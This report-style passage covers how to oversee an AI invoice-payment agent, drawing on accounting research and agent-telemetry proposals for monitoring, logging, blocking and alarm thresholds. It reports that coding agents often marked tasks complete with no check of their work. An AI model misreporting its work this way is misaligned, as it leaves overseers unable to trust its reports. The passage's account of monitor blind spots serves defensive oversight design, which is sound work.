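The table shows Ashraf's estimates for the first and eleventh years after automation, relative to what his model would predict for the same company without automation. The percentages for fees and meetings are converted from his log-scale coefficients.

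| Measure | First year | Eleventh year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | 5% higher | 16% lower |
| Audit committee meetings | 7% more | 18% fewer |
| Share-price reaction to a disclosed material weakness | No clear difference | 19 percentage points worse |

For a company that would otherwise pay its auditor $1 million and hold eight audit committee meetings a year, this means a fee of about $1.05 million and eight or nine meetings at first, and about $840,000 and six or seven meetings by the eleventh year. Fees return to their earlier level in about the third year, and meetings in the third or fourth.

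Those dates are approximate because the model fits a straight line from the first year to the eleventh. It would have produced a steady decline even if oversight had dropped sharply in year five and then stayed level. The figures in the right-hand column are also based on few companies, because only those that automated at the very start of the period could reach an eleventh year by 2019.

A lower fee does not necessarily mean less care. An auditor can often test an automated control once, where a manual control would require a sample of 25, and so may charge less for equally good work. The fall in meetings is harder to explain this way. Audit committees also shrank slightly after automation, by about one director for every nine companies.

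The share-price result compares a company's return with the market's over the three days around the disclosure of a material weakness. Ashraf takes the worse reactions in later years as a sign that the weaknesses were more serious, and suggests that reduced oversight had allowed this. He did not measure the seriousness of the weaknesses directly, or test whether share prices fell furthest at the companies that had cut oversight the most. Investors may instead have been more surprised by a weakness at a company with automated controls. The sample was also small, with 731 disclosures, and few of them can have come from companies that had automated many years before.

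The link between less oversight and worse failures is therefore plausible but unproven. There is better evidence that oversight declined, since the decline appears in fees, meetings and committee size. For anyone planning to monitor an AI agent, this is a warning that oversight could also decline in the years after a successful launch, when nothing seems to be going wrong.

### Complex systems and faults that spread

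Other research on accounting technology is less encouraging. *The Implications of IT Environment on the Audit and Financial Reporting Quality* (Choudhary, Sigler and Ramadas, 2022) measures how complex companies' financial reporting systems are and estimates how much extra audit work this caused. Ashraf cites a 2023 paper in which the same researchers found that companies with complex systems were more likely to restate their accounts.

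Sigler, Choudhary and Ramadas, in *Putting the IT in AudIT Risk*, used confidential PCAOB data to study whether auditors make up for this. Auditors did more work and identified more risks at companies with complex systems, but on average they still failed to deal with all the risks that the complexity created. Audits went better when audit firms assigned more experienced managers to the technology work. Those managers' clients also had more reliable systems, though this may be because well-run companies get better auditors.

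These findings need not contradict Ashraf's. He studied companies that automated some accounting task or control, while Choudhary and colleagues studied how complicated the whole set of systems was. A script that blocks unmatched invoices removes a step that a clerk could get wrong. Five such scripts that pass data between four systems create new places for an error to start, and few people may understand all of them. In the same year, a company can prevent some errors by automating a control and introduce others by making its systems more complicated.

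A fault in shared technology can also affect many controls at once. Klamm and Watson (2009), in *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses*, examined 490 companies that had reported material weaknesses under section 404. Companies with weaknesses related to information technology reported more weaknesses overall, and more misstated accounts, than the others. Poor management could have caused both kinds of problem, so this does not prove that one fault led to the others. But the link is plausible, because someone who can secretly edit a payment approval program can affect every payment, while a manager who forgets an approval affects only one.

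The share of companies with ineffective controls that cited technology problems rose from 16.4% in the first year of section 404 to 21.4% in the second, according to a tally in the *Journal of Accountancy*. The number of companies citing these problems fell from 98 to 86, so the share rose only because other failures fell faster. More recently, KPMG has described technology issues as a primary driver of control problems. It also reports that the share of material weaknesses attributed to a lack of accounting staff or expertise rose from 34% in 2021 to 60% in 2024. A company short of accountants has a strong reason to automate but too few people who can tell whether the automation is working.

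### A retracted experiment on monitored managers

Monitoring may also change the behaviour of the people being monitored, but the best-known accounting experiment on this question cannot be used as evidence. In *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008) reported randomly assigning 72 experienced managers to periodic or continuous monitoring, and to short-term or long-term incentives. They claimed that continuous monitoring made managers with short-term incentives less likely to manipulate earnings, and that it also made managers less willing to continue with a risky but viable project.

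The American Accounting Association retracted the paper in 2015, along with many others by James Hunton. According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), his university had concluded that he fabricated data in two papers but could not tell which others were affected. His co-authors could not produce the original data or confirm that the studies took place as described. The association found no evidence that the co-authors knew of the misconduct. Retraction Watch also lists a 2010 follow-up, "Continuous monitoring and the status quo effect", among the retracted papers.

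The retraction means that the experiment gives no reason to believe the effects it reported, though they may still be real. Citing the experiment therefore doesn't support an argument for or against continuous monitoring.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins, and monitored and penalised their mistakes but not their punctuality or honesty. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh. It made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty, and had no effect on theft, which about 10% of them committed. Students identifying coins are very different from finance managers, but the result suggests that monitoring one part of a job can make people do another part worse.

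### Which of the invoice agent's checks to automate

None of these studies covers an AI agent, so the advice below about the payments agent from the earlier examples is an inference from accounting evidence.

The best candidates for automation are checks that compare one record with another under a fixed rule. People do these badly because the work is dull and the errors are rare. Ashraf argues for automation on the grounds that a program that compares two numbers does not forget, make mistakes or collude, as people do. The program should run outside the agent, and the agent should not be able to change it. A short matching script that nobody can easily alter meets the PCAOB's condition for a lower-risk control, but an agent whose behaviour varies with its inputs does not.

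| Check | What a program can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the invoice agree with the order and delivery record? | Block payment if they differ | Check in a sample that the goods arrived |
| Has someone split an invoice to stay under the approval limit? | Add up payments to each supplier over a week | Decide whether a flagged group has a good explanation |
| Have the supplier's bank details changed? | Hold the next payment | Telephone the supplier on a number already on file |
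| Has anyone changed the agent or the checking program? | Block changes that lack approval | Read the change and decide whether to approve it |

In each case the program uses the company's records, and the person checks whether they are true. The $48,200 payment to a thief would pass the invoice check, and only the hold on changed bank details would stop it.

Radical Compliance similarly argues that a company that automates invoice matching might be able to drop a supervisor's review of each match, but would need tighter control over who can tamper with the process. Its auditors would also have to check that nobody had altered the invoice data or the account numbers, since an altered invoice can still match its payment. Klamm and Watson's results suggest giving priority to the control over tampering. The engineers who maintain the agent should not also be able to edit the program that checks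 it.

The company has reason to keep the number of automated checks small. Each one adds to the complexity that auditors struggled with in Choudhary and colleagues' work, and adds alarms, which staff may stop reading if there are too many. A second AI agent that reviews the first might catch errors that no fixed rule covers, but it is one more system whose behaviour can change. The company should use it alongside the fixed checks, not instead of them.

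### Fix the amount of human review in advance

Before the agent starts work, the company should also decide how many payments people will review when there has been no alarm. Suppose someone outside the payments team picks 60 such payments at random each month. A reviewer compares each one with the original documents and confirms the bank details and the delivery with someone outside the payments office. After a quiet year, a manager proposes cutting the number to ten.

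| Payments reviewed in a month | Chance of finding at least one wrong payment if 5% are wrong | Chance if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every wrong payment in the sample, so the real chances of detecting errors are lower. After the cut, the company would be more likely than not to miss a 5% error rate in any given month. The dashboard would look the same as before, because these errors raise no alarm.

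A lack of alerts is a poor reason to reduce the review, since a monitor that misses every error also raises no alerts. The review's results are a better reason, but they justify less confidence than a manager might expect. If a year of reviews covers 720 payments and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. For an agent that makes 20,000 payments a year, that is up to roughly 80 wrong payments. The company may decide to accept 80 small errors, but it should make that decision explicitly, knowing the number.

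A workable policy would set a minimum number of reviews and let only the audit committee, or someone else who does not own the agent, lower it. Anyone proposing a cut would have to show what error rate the past reviews rule out and what the smaller sample could still detect. The minimum would return to its original level whenever the company changed the agent's model, instructions or tools, because earlier results may not apply to the new version. The policy should also require a separate sample of large payments and recently changed accounts, since a random sample of 60 may contain none of them.

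The commitment should last at least five years. Ashraf estimates that oversight fell back to its old level in about the third or fourth year after automation, so a two-year commitment would expire shortly before the decline it was meant to prevent. The audit committee could also fix the number of meetings each year at which it discusses the agent, and keep to that number even when there is nothing alarming to discuss.

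The budget should include the reviewers' time from the start. At 20 minutes a payment, 60 reviews a month take 20 hours. If the company justifies the agent by assuming that the payments office will need no people, somebody will eventually cut those hours to deliver the promised saving. The company also shouldn't judge reviewers mainly by how many payments they clear. Reviewers judged that way could easily neglect to read the invoices, just as people in the coin experiment neglected a part of the job that nobody was measuring.

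## Decide what to record from an AI agent

Automated checks can only use recorded data, so before its agent starts work, a company has to decide what to record and where the recording software will run. Auditors faced a similar decision with earlier accounting systems and came up with two designs.

In 1989 the accounting researchers Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed embedded audit modules, the auditor's code placed inside the company's database application. A module examines each transaction as the application processes it and copies suspicious ones to a file for the auditor. In 1991 Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a separate monitoring layer, developed for billing systems at AT&T. It took figures from the billing system, compared them with expected values, and raised an alarm if the difference was too large.

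An embedded module can check each payment early enough to stop it. But the module depends on the system it checks, and the engineers who maintain that system can usually change the module or switch it off. A separate layer is easier to protect from those engineers, but it can check only the data the system provides, often after the money has gone. A company has the same choice with an AI agent. It can put recording code inside the agent's software, or it can use records from the accounting system and the bank.

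*Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) reports that half of the companies that answered a 2006 PwC survey used some form of continuous auditing. That could include very limited use, so a trial at a single company is more informative.

### What Siemens could turn into rules

Siemens's US internal IT audit department tried the separate design in the mid-2000s. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes the pilot. The monitoring software was independent of the company's main business system. It could read from that system's application tier, the layer of programs that applies the business rules, but not change anything there.

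To save time and money, the Siemens team started from the audit programme the company had already approved, a list of steps for auditors such as checking that only authorised staff can change supplier records. Software can do part of that step by listing everyone who can change the records and comparing the names with an approved list. It can't judge whether the approved list was sensible, or whether a manager has a good reason for adding a name. The team had to separate the parts it could write as rules from the rest, which forced it to reorganise some of the audit.

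Alles and colleagues concluded that people had "grossly underestimated" how much of an audit, including some of the auditor's judgment, could be formalised as rules. Benefunder's *Automating auditing methods to perform control and risk assessments for business processing*, a profile of Vasarhelyi's research, reports that his work automated 63% of the auditor's actions on an audit action sheet. A master's paper by Walker gives 68% for Siemens. Either way, about a third of the steps still needed a person. Both figures measure how much work the software took over, so they don't show whether it found more failed controls than the auditors had.

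Benefunder also describes a method from the Siemens work, in which software compares the controls in a business system with a baseline and reports the differences. This would suit an AI agent well because its model version, instructions, tools and payment limit are settings that someone can change. A nightly comparison with the approved settings would show that an engineer had raised the payment limit from $50,000 to $500,000, even if the agent had not yet made a large payment.

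Checking the settings does not reveal a bad payment made under good settings. By 2008 Siemens was also using commercial software from ACL to flag exceptions in its purchasing and payments, according to Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008). The company with an invoice agent needs records of both the agent's settings and its payments. It also needs a plan for handling alarms, since the Siemens team found it critical to prevent floods of them.

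### The record of one payment

Most recent proposals for agent telemetry build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. In OpenTelemetry, a trace records one job from start to finish. It contains a span for each step, which records the step's start time, end time, status and a link to the step that caused it. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reviewer can follow such links back from a result to the step where the problem began.

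A good trace of the invoice agent's $48,200 payment to a thief would contain the thief's email, the model version and the instructions in force. It would also include the tool call that changed the supplier's record, with the old and new account numbers, followed by the call to the payment tool and the bank's reply. Each step would include the agent's own identity and its permissions at that moment. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) warns against giving an agent a person's login, because no one can then tell from the logs which of them acted.

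The trace should end with the state of the ledger and the bank account, taken from those systems rather than from the agent's report, because a request to pay doesn't prove that the payment happened. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 3,548 requests by coding agents to edit a file and found that 40 (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that recorded only the requests would have shown all 40 edits as done.

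| Record | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and times | The agent paid before matching the invoice, or paid twice | The agent matched the invoice carelessly |
| Inputs and instructions | The new account number came from an unfamiliar address | The sender of a normal-looking email was a thief |
| Tool calls and replies | The bank rejected a payment that the agent reported as made | The agent acted through a tool that keeps no log |
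| Identity and permissions | The agent had a power that nobody had approved | The agent misused a power it was meant to have |
| Approvals | Nobody approved the payment, or the wrong person did | The manager approved it without reading it |
| Ledger and bank balance | The amount in the books differs from the amount paid | The books correctly show a payment to the wrong party |

The $48,200 payment could pass all six checks because it was a well-formed payment to the wrong party. Only the telephone call to the supplier would reveal the error, so the telemetry should also record who made the call, which number they called, and what the supplier said. If the agent only writes "bank details confirmed", the dashboard should show this as the agent's claim.

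The change of account and the payment may also belong to different traces, because the agent handled the email and the invoice as separate jobs. They were 16 minutes apart here, but they could easily be weeks apart. In Khan and Kumar K S's data, when one coding session used a file that another session had written, the median gap was 8.8 days. A rule that linked two sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only six of the 24 pairs that had shared work. The invoice agent's records should include the supplier's number at every step, so that a check can find every event involving that supplier.

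Some failures appear only in a series of actions. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) give the example of a $4,800 transfer that looks normal alone but suggests fraud when it is the fifth in a row to the same destination. They propose a system to detect such sequences but have not yet tested it empirically.

Many agents also write out their reasoning, which a company may want to keep as a clue to why the agent acted. But it can be incomplete, and it is becoming less reliable as models get better at solving hard problems without writing out the steps.

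### Stopping an action or only watching it

The recent proposals record broadly similar things. They differ more in what happens after recording, particularly in whether the system can stop the agent.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at the bank Barclays that follows an agent's actions in order. In the paper's example, the agent calls the bank transfer tool, and the system reports a violation if a manager's approval doesn't arrive within 60 seconds. The system can then require human approval for risky decisions, stop the agent from making new plans, take away some of its tools, or move it to an isolated environment where the tools return simulated answers. The 60-second rule prevents unapproved transfers only if the transfer tool also waits for the approval.

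In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) label each step with the type of data involved, the legal jurisdiction, and the agents that have handled the data. Suppose one agent passes a European customer's details to a second, which forwards them to a third in the United States. Each transfer may look acceptable alone, as each commission payment did in PwC's example, but the labels show where the data came from. If an agent keeps breaking rules, the system escalates from an alert to quarantine, which removes the agent's access to tools.

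Oswal and Cadeddu want the agent to ask permission before every action. A separate service would compare each request with the company's policies and refuse any action that no policy allows. They argue that controlling network access is too crude, because permission to reach the payments system does not determine which payments the agent may make.

Blocking adds time to each request, and if the permission service breaks down, every agent that relies on it has to stop. For an invoice agent, blocking is usually still worthwhile, since most suppliers can wait a day and the company may never recover money it has sent to a thief. By contrast, when records arrive too far out of order, MI9 is designed to risk missing a violation rather than halt legitimate work by mistake, which Wang and colleagues think is often the worse error. That may be true for a trading agent halfway through hedging a position,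 but it rarely is for an agent paying suppliers.

Other systems mainly watch. Soei, which Khan and Kumar K S built at Intel, reads the logs of coding agents and cannot approve, edit or stop anything. It compares an agent's claim that a task is finished with evidence that someone or something checked the work. Traccia collects traces, human reviews and incident reports into files for regulators. It can reject some suspicious requests before they reach the model, but Naik and colleagues say it works mostly in an "observe and alert" mode and leave actively blocking agents' operations to later versions.

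Commercial dashboards also rely on this kind of record. *Control 3.14*, a June 2026 guide for financial firms, covers the data behind Microsoft's Agent 365 dashboard: sessions, tool calls, response times and "exceptions". The exceptions are software errors, not transactions that break a rule, so a payment to a thief that goes through without an error does not raise the dashboard's exception rate.

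COSO published guidance on generative AI in February 2026. According to Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, a company should keep an inventory of its uses of AI, control changes to prompts, and log the model version, prompts, key inputs and outputs, and approvals. It should also monitor performance continuously. Deloitte suggests tracking the number and size of transactions and how often people override the system. These measures can help show that an agent's behaviour has changed, but one false payment of ordinary size would hardly change them.

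| Proposal | Main records | Can it stop an action? | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MI9 | Goals, plans, tool calls, messages between agents | Yes | 1,033 scenarios written by a language model |
| Pathak and Jain | Tool calls, data type, jurisdiction, chain of agents | Yes | Five live agents with planted violations, and 12,000 further traces |
| Oswal and Cadeddu | Identity, requests, decisions, signed log | Yes | Private pilots, with no measured results |
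| Naik and colleagues, Traccia | Traces, safety checks, human reviews, incidents | Some requests, but mostly it only alerts | One illustrative loan application |
| Khan and Kumar K S, Soei | Edits, checks, claims of completion | No | 45 real coding sessions |
| COSO's guidance | Model version, prompts, inputs, outputs, approvals | Only through controls the company adds | No test, as it is guidance |
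| Agent 365, in *Control 3.14* | Sessions, tool calls, software errors | No, but errors can trigger alerts | The guide reports no test of detection |

### How far to trust the test results

MI9 has the highest detection rate, at 99.81%. Two alternatives built from existing tools detected 93.98% and 68.52% of the violations in the same scenarios. But language models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results, so the test is weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in a real payments office. MI9 also blocked only about 58% of the attempted violations as they happened, and the blocking rate matters more than the detection rate when the company can't reverse a payment.

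Pathak and Jain ran a more realistic test, with five working agents that processed orders for an online shop. They planted 25 violations among 500 operations and repeated this ten times. Their system stopped 98.3% of the 250 violations before the operation finished. Separate checks on each agent stopped 78.8%, and an ordinary dashboard stopped 27.1%. The dashboard figure is hard to interpret, because the dashboard could not block anything automatically. It took about 15 seconds to show a violation, which is too slow for an operation that takes milliseconds.

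The planted violations followed known patterns, and Pathak and Jain acknowledge that they do not know how their system would perform against an agent that adapts. They also deliberately compared their system with alternatives that lacked its data on how information had passed between agents, because that data is the main thing their proposal adds. The result therefore shows more about the value of the data than about how well the system blocks violations.

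They also report that the system prevented 99.7% of violations in 12,000 traces with no planted violations, and treat this as the more realistic figure. The figure appears to use the wrong denominator. About 37 violations escaped, which is 0.3% of the 12,000 traces, not of the violations among them. If 5% of the traces had contained a violation, as in the first test, there would have been 600 violations, and the system would have prevented about 94% of them.

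Soei's results are less favorable to the technology and more useful, because they come from real work. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 sessions that one developer held with coding agents between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next, and found 893 in which an agent had edited code. In each of those, they looked for any check after the last edit, such as running the program, opening the page in a browser or running a formal test.

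They estimate that 23.4% of these episodes ended with no such check (95% confidence interval: 17.1% to 35.7%). The agents also marked 322 tasks as complete after making edits, and 186 of those (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim. A dashboard that counted completed tasks would have shown all 322 as done.

The first estimate depends on the definition of a check. An early version of the software missed several informal kinds and put the share of unverified episodes at 42.1%. The first author then inspected samples of 30 episodes and improved the rules. Soei still can't detect checks that the developer made outside the session, which would make the estimate overstate how much work went unchecked. It also counts failed checks the same as passed ones, so the remaining 76.6% of episodes did not all end with working code.

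These rates come from one developer and one product, and an invoice agent's could be very different. The method is more likely to carry over. For each payment the agent marked as "verified", the company can look for evidence that someone other than the agent confirmed the supplier's details after they last changed.

No proposal in the table has been shown to catch real wrong payments that its designers didn't already know about. The case for blocking payments to recently changed accounts therefore rests on how payments work, not on the 98% and 99% figures.

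### Find what is missing from the record

A check that starts from the log cannot find a payment that was never logged. To find missing entries, auditors start from an outside record, such as the bank statement, and look for each item in the company's own records.

Suppose the bank statement shows 1,700 supplier payments in a month. The agent's telemetry accounts for 1,640 of them, and the records of clerks who still make payments by hand account for 52. The company needs to explain the remaining eight, which might come from an agent that nobody registered, a former employee's login, or an hour when the logging software was down. The company should get the statement directly from the bank, so that neither the agent nor the people who run it can edit it first.

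Unregistered agents are a common concern in these proposals. COSO's guidance refers to "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without telling the people responsible for controls. *Control 3.14* warns that an agent built outside Microsoft's own tools does not appear in the dashboard's figures until developers add a software kit to it. Until then, the dashboard might show every agent in good order while a missing one is causing trouble. Once the kit is added, the dashboard still has no history from before that day, and the guide advises telling internal audit about the gap if the agent affects financial reporting.

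Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing several incomplete lists of agents: those that appear in the company's code, those that are running, and those that have a login. An agent that has a login but appears nowhere in the code deserves attention first. This idea is still far from routine use, even in their own product. They have written and tested software to search code for agents, but the running system does not use it yet.

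A registered agent may still do things that the log does not capture, because coverage depends on how its developers built it. Wang and colleagues note that some frameworks report an agent's plans and messages, while others report little beyond its outward actions. The safest place to record a payment is therefore the payment system, since every payment has to go through it regardless of which software made the request. The company should also give the agent access only to tools that keep a log.

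Software can also look for gaps within the log. Pathak and Jain trained a statistical model on 8,000 normal traces to learn which records usually follow one another and raise an alarm when an expected one was missing. In their tests, it detected 92.3% of missing records, compared with 71% for a simpler method that counted events. This may help with an agent's intermediate steps, which don't appear on the bank statement. For payments, comparing the log with the bank statement is simpler and doesn't require training a model.

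Records can also change after the event. Several of the proposals protect them with a hash, a short code computed from a record that changes if the record is altered. In a hash chain, each record's code is computed from its own contents and the previous record's code, so changing one record breaks every later link. Khan and Kumar K S altered a single entry in the middle of a log of 42,398 events, and their software detected the change.

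But a hash chain does not show that a record was true when it entered the log, or that every action reached the log. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a company that runs the log and also controls the signing key could rewrite the history, though anyone with an earlier copy could prove it. The company should therefore send a copy of the log every day to someone who doesn't report to the agent's owner, such as internal audit. The agent should be able to add records but not change or delete them.

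The monitoring software can fail silently too. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their own programs, which was supposed to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days and therefore found no errors, while its status was ready. A dashboard should show evidence of work, such as "1,640 payments checked, last check at 02:00", instead of a green light that stays on until something reports a problem.

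### Decide how long to keep the records, and who may read them

A detailed log contains information that many people should not see. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. The agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands. An invoice agent's log would also contain bank details and private correspondence.

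Soei deals with this by storing no content. It keeps only facts such as which file changed and when, and its log takes up a fifth of the space of the original records. That makes sense for seeing whether somebody checked a piece of code, but it would not work as the only record for the invoice agent, because an investigator would need to read the email that led to the $48,200 payment. The company could keep such documents in a separate store that few people can open, and put only their hashes in the main log. A reviewer could then confirm that the stored email is the one the agent read, and most dashboard users would never see it.

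The retention period should reflect how long failures stay hidden. The false entries at Macy's went on for almost three years, so a one-year log would have lost most of the evidence by the time anyone looked. *Control 3.14* warns that Microsoft's audit log keeps records for one year under one of its common licences, while US broker-dealers must keep most of their books and records for six. The software that displays old logs also needs checking. In the Soei study, a viewer that loaded only about the first two megabytes of each session would have left out 48.1% of the data, all of it from the six longest logs.

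## Set alarm thresholds and follow up the alarms

A tester who samples 25 payments has at most 25 to follow up. If software checks all 200,000 payments a company makes in a year and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones, somebody has to look into about 2,000 false alarms. In *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) call this exception overload. They argue that it explains why few organisations use continuous auditing after three decades of research. They say auditors who can't keep up with the alarms go back to sampling or turn the system off.

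This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Early pilots, including the one at Siemens, struggled with the number of alarms, but few studies have followed companies that use such systems in their ordinary work. For *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, Best, Singh and Halliday (2023) interviewed six Australian assurance professionals, who described floods of alarms as a key barrier, but six interviews can't show how common the problem is. Companies also face other obstacles, such as getting data out of their accounting systems.

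One of the six pointed out that there may be many alarms because staff routinely ignore a policy, and that people then switch the alarms off because there are so many. Those alarms are true, and switching them off hides a broken control. Before a company makes a monitor less sensitive, someone should investigate a random sample of its alarms, perhaps 50, to find out whether most of them are false.

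### Ranking the alarms

Most continuous auditing systems flag a payment when it breaks a rule written by an auditor. These rules make it hard to control the number of alarms. An auditor who gets 10,000 alarms from a $50,000 limit can raise the limit to $75,000, but has to run the system again to learn how many alarms remain. The system would also no longer flag a fraudulent payment of $60,000.

In 2016, Li, Chan and Kogan proposed ranking the alarms. Auditors rate how suspicious each broken rule is, and the software combines these ratings into one score for each transaction using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence. Auditors investigate the highest scores first and record which transactions were real errors, and the software uses their findings to adjust later scores.

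Svanberg and colleagues report that this method ranked alarms effectively on real company data. They object that it takes a lot of work to set up, that one company's scores may not suit another, and that the scores become harder to explain as the software adjusts them. They also say that such systems don't let auditors control the number of alarms. That seems too strong, since an auditor with a ranked list can stop after the first 50.

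A later study by Rozario and Issa shows how much ranking can help. They worked with the internal auditors of a US county who were looking for duplicate payments. Of 6,980 suspicious payments, only seven were real duplicates. By investigating the 800 that ranked highest, the auditors could expect to find four of the seven. They would open 200 alarms for each duplicate found, instead of about 1,000. But the other three would remain among the 6,180 unopened alarms.

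Checking totals instead of single payments also reduces the number of alarms, but it loses detail. When the invoice agent sent $48,200 to a thief, the invoice was genuine, so the weekly total for that supplier would have looked normal.

### Thresholds at a Swedish pension agency

Svanberg and colleagues tried machine learning at the agency that manages pensions for Swedish government employees. In the second quarter of 2022, the agency received employment information on more than 280,000 people. Employers sometimes fail to report that someone has left, or report a departure that never happened, and these mistakes can stay in the register for years.

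The test used records on 131,039 people. The agency's internal audit expert had labelled the records of 6,538 people, about 5%, as containing an error of this kind that somebody had later corrected. Svanberg and colleagues trained a model on nine-tenths of the records and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this until they had tested every record. The model estimated the probability of an error for each person. An auditor can choose a threshold, and the system flags everyone at or above it.

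The table gives the results at each threshold. The last two columns follow from the published rates and are approximate.

| Threshold | Precision | Detection rate | Alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26% | 70% | 17,600 | 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 31% | 62% | 13,100 | 2,500 |
| 0.20 | 36% | 51% | 9,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.25 | 47% | 35% | 4,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.30 | 53% | 29% | 3,600 | 4,600 |
| 0.35 | 59% | 26% | 2,900 | 4,800 |
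| 0.40 | 65% | 23% | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| 0.45 | 69% | 20% | 1,900 | 5,200 |
| 0.50 | 73% | 18% | 1,600 | 5,400 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 removes about nine-tenths of the alarms, but the system then finds only 18% of the errors. This rate is easy to confuse with precision, the share of alarms that are real errors. At one point Svanberg and colleagues describe the 0.50 setting as "accurately identifying 73% of errors", but 73% is its precision.

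Both rates count only errors that somebody had already noticed. Some of the 435 false alarms at the 0.50 threshold may be real errors that nobody has corrected yet, in which case the true precision is higher than 73%. The model may also be worse at finding the kinds of error that people tend to overlook, which would make the true detection rate lower than 18%.

The system can also show which details raised a person's score. In the pilot, records from one public authority were much more likely to raise an alarm than records from another. An auditor could call the first authority and ask how it reports departures, which might fix hundreds of errors at once. But a detail that raised the score did not necessarily cause the error.

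Svanberg and colleagues say that their method needs at least 1,000 labelled errors, an error rate above 1%, and stable data and business processes. They advise against using it when the error rate is below 0.5%. They consider it impossible to train an effective model for fraud, which they put at less than 0.01% of cases. They still argue that the county's auditors would have been better off with thresholds, although seven duplicates among 6,980 alarms is far too few to meet their own conditions.

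An invoice agent would probably fail to meet these conditions too. If one action in 10,000 is wrong, the company would have to find every wrong action among ten million to collect 1,000 examples. By then it may have changed the agent's model or instructions, so the old examples might no longer resemble the new errors.

### Why rare failures produce so many false alarms

Suppose a large group of companies uses the invoice agent for all its subsidiaries. The agent takes 100,000 actions a day, counting every document it reads, record it changes and payment it releases. One action in 10,000 is wrong, or ten a day. The monitor detects 90% of wrong actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct ones.

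The monitor will raise nine true alarms a day. It will also raise about 1,000 false ones, because 1% of 99,990 correct actions is about 1,000. Its precision is therefore:

true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the work takes about 168 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The reviewers will open about 111 false alarms for each wrong action they find.

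The general formula is precision = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate, and *f* is the share of correct actions that set off a false alarm. When *p* is very small, even a low *f* produces far more false alarms than true ones.

If 5% of the agent's actions were wrong, as in the Swedish data, the same monitor would raise 4,500 true alarms and 950 false ones, with 83% precision. If one action in 10,000 were wrong, it would reach 50% precision only if it raised false alarms on at most about one in 11,000 correct actions.

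A vendor could truthfully advertise this monitor as 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of actions correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. A buyer should instead ask for the detection rate and the number of false alarms per 10,000 correct actions, measured on data in which failures are about as rare as in the buyer's own business.

### Three ways to reduce the alarms

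The company could set a stricter threshold, so that the monitor flags an action only when it calculates a higher probability of error. Suppose this reduces false alarms from 1% of correct actions to 0.1%, and the detection rate from 90% to 60%.

It could add a second-stage check, a slower program that examines each alarm using more information, such as the original invoice and the supplier's past payments. Suppose this program discards 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the true ones.

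Or it could monitor only the 5,000 actions a day that change bank details or release money. Suppose six of the ten wrong actions are among them.

| Design | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Hours of review a day | Wrong actions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 168 | 1 |
| Stricter threshold | 6 | 100 | 18 | 4 |
| Second-stage check | 8.1 | 50 | 10 | 1.9 |
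| Narrower scope | 5.4 | 50 | 9 | 4.6 |
| Narrower scope and second-stage check | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

The second-stage check does well here partly because the example assumes it has better information than the monitor. If both programs used the same data, they would often make mistakes on the same actions, and the check would remove fewer false alarms. The check also costs money to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a design of this kind, which the company uses to monitor its own models during training and testing. Cheap detectors run all the time and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

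The narrower scope may be less risky than it looks in the table. An agent that misreads an invoice usually does no harm until it pays the wrong amount, so a check on the payment might still catch the error. The company should examine the four wrong actions outside the scope before deciding to ignore them.

Svanberg and colleagues say a company would ideally set the threshold where the cost of following up alarms equals the value of the errors found. They did not have the figures to do this for the pension agency, but a company can make a rough estimate. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each alarm, opening an alarm costs $10. At a precision of 0.9%, opening an average alarm is worthwhile only if catching a wrong action saves more than about $1,100.

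An alarm about a $48,200 payment would be worth opening even if the chance of an error were only 0.1%, because the expected saving would be about $48. The company should therefore rank alarms by the probability of an error multiplied by the amount at stake, instead of using one probability threshold for all of them. The amount should include other recent payments to the same account, since a thief can split a large payment into small ones.

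### Knight Capital: 97 emails that nobody acted on

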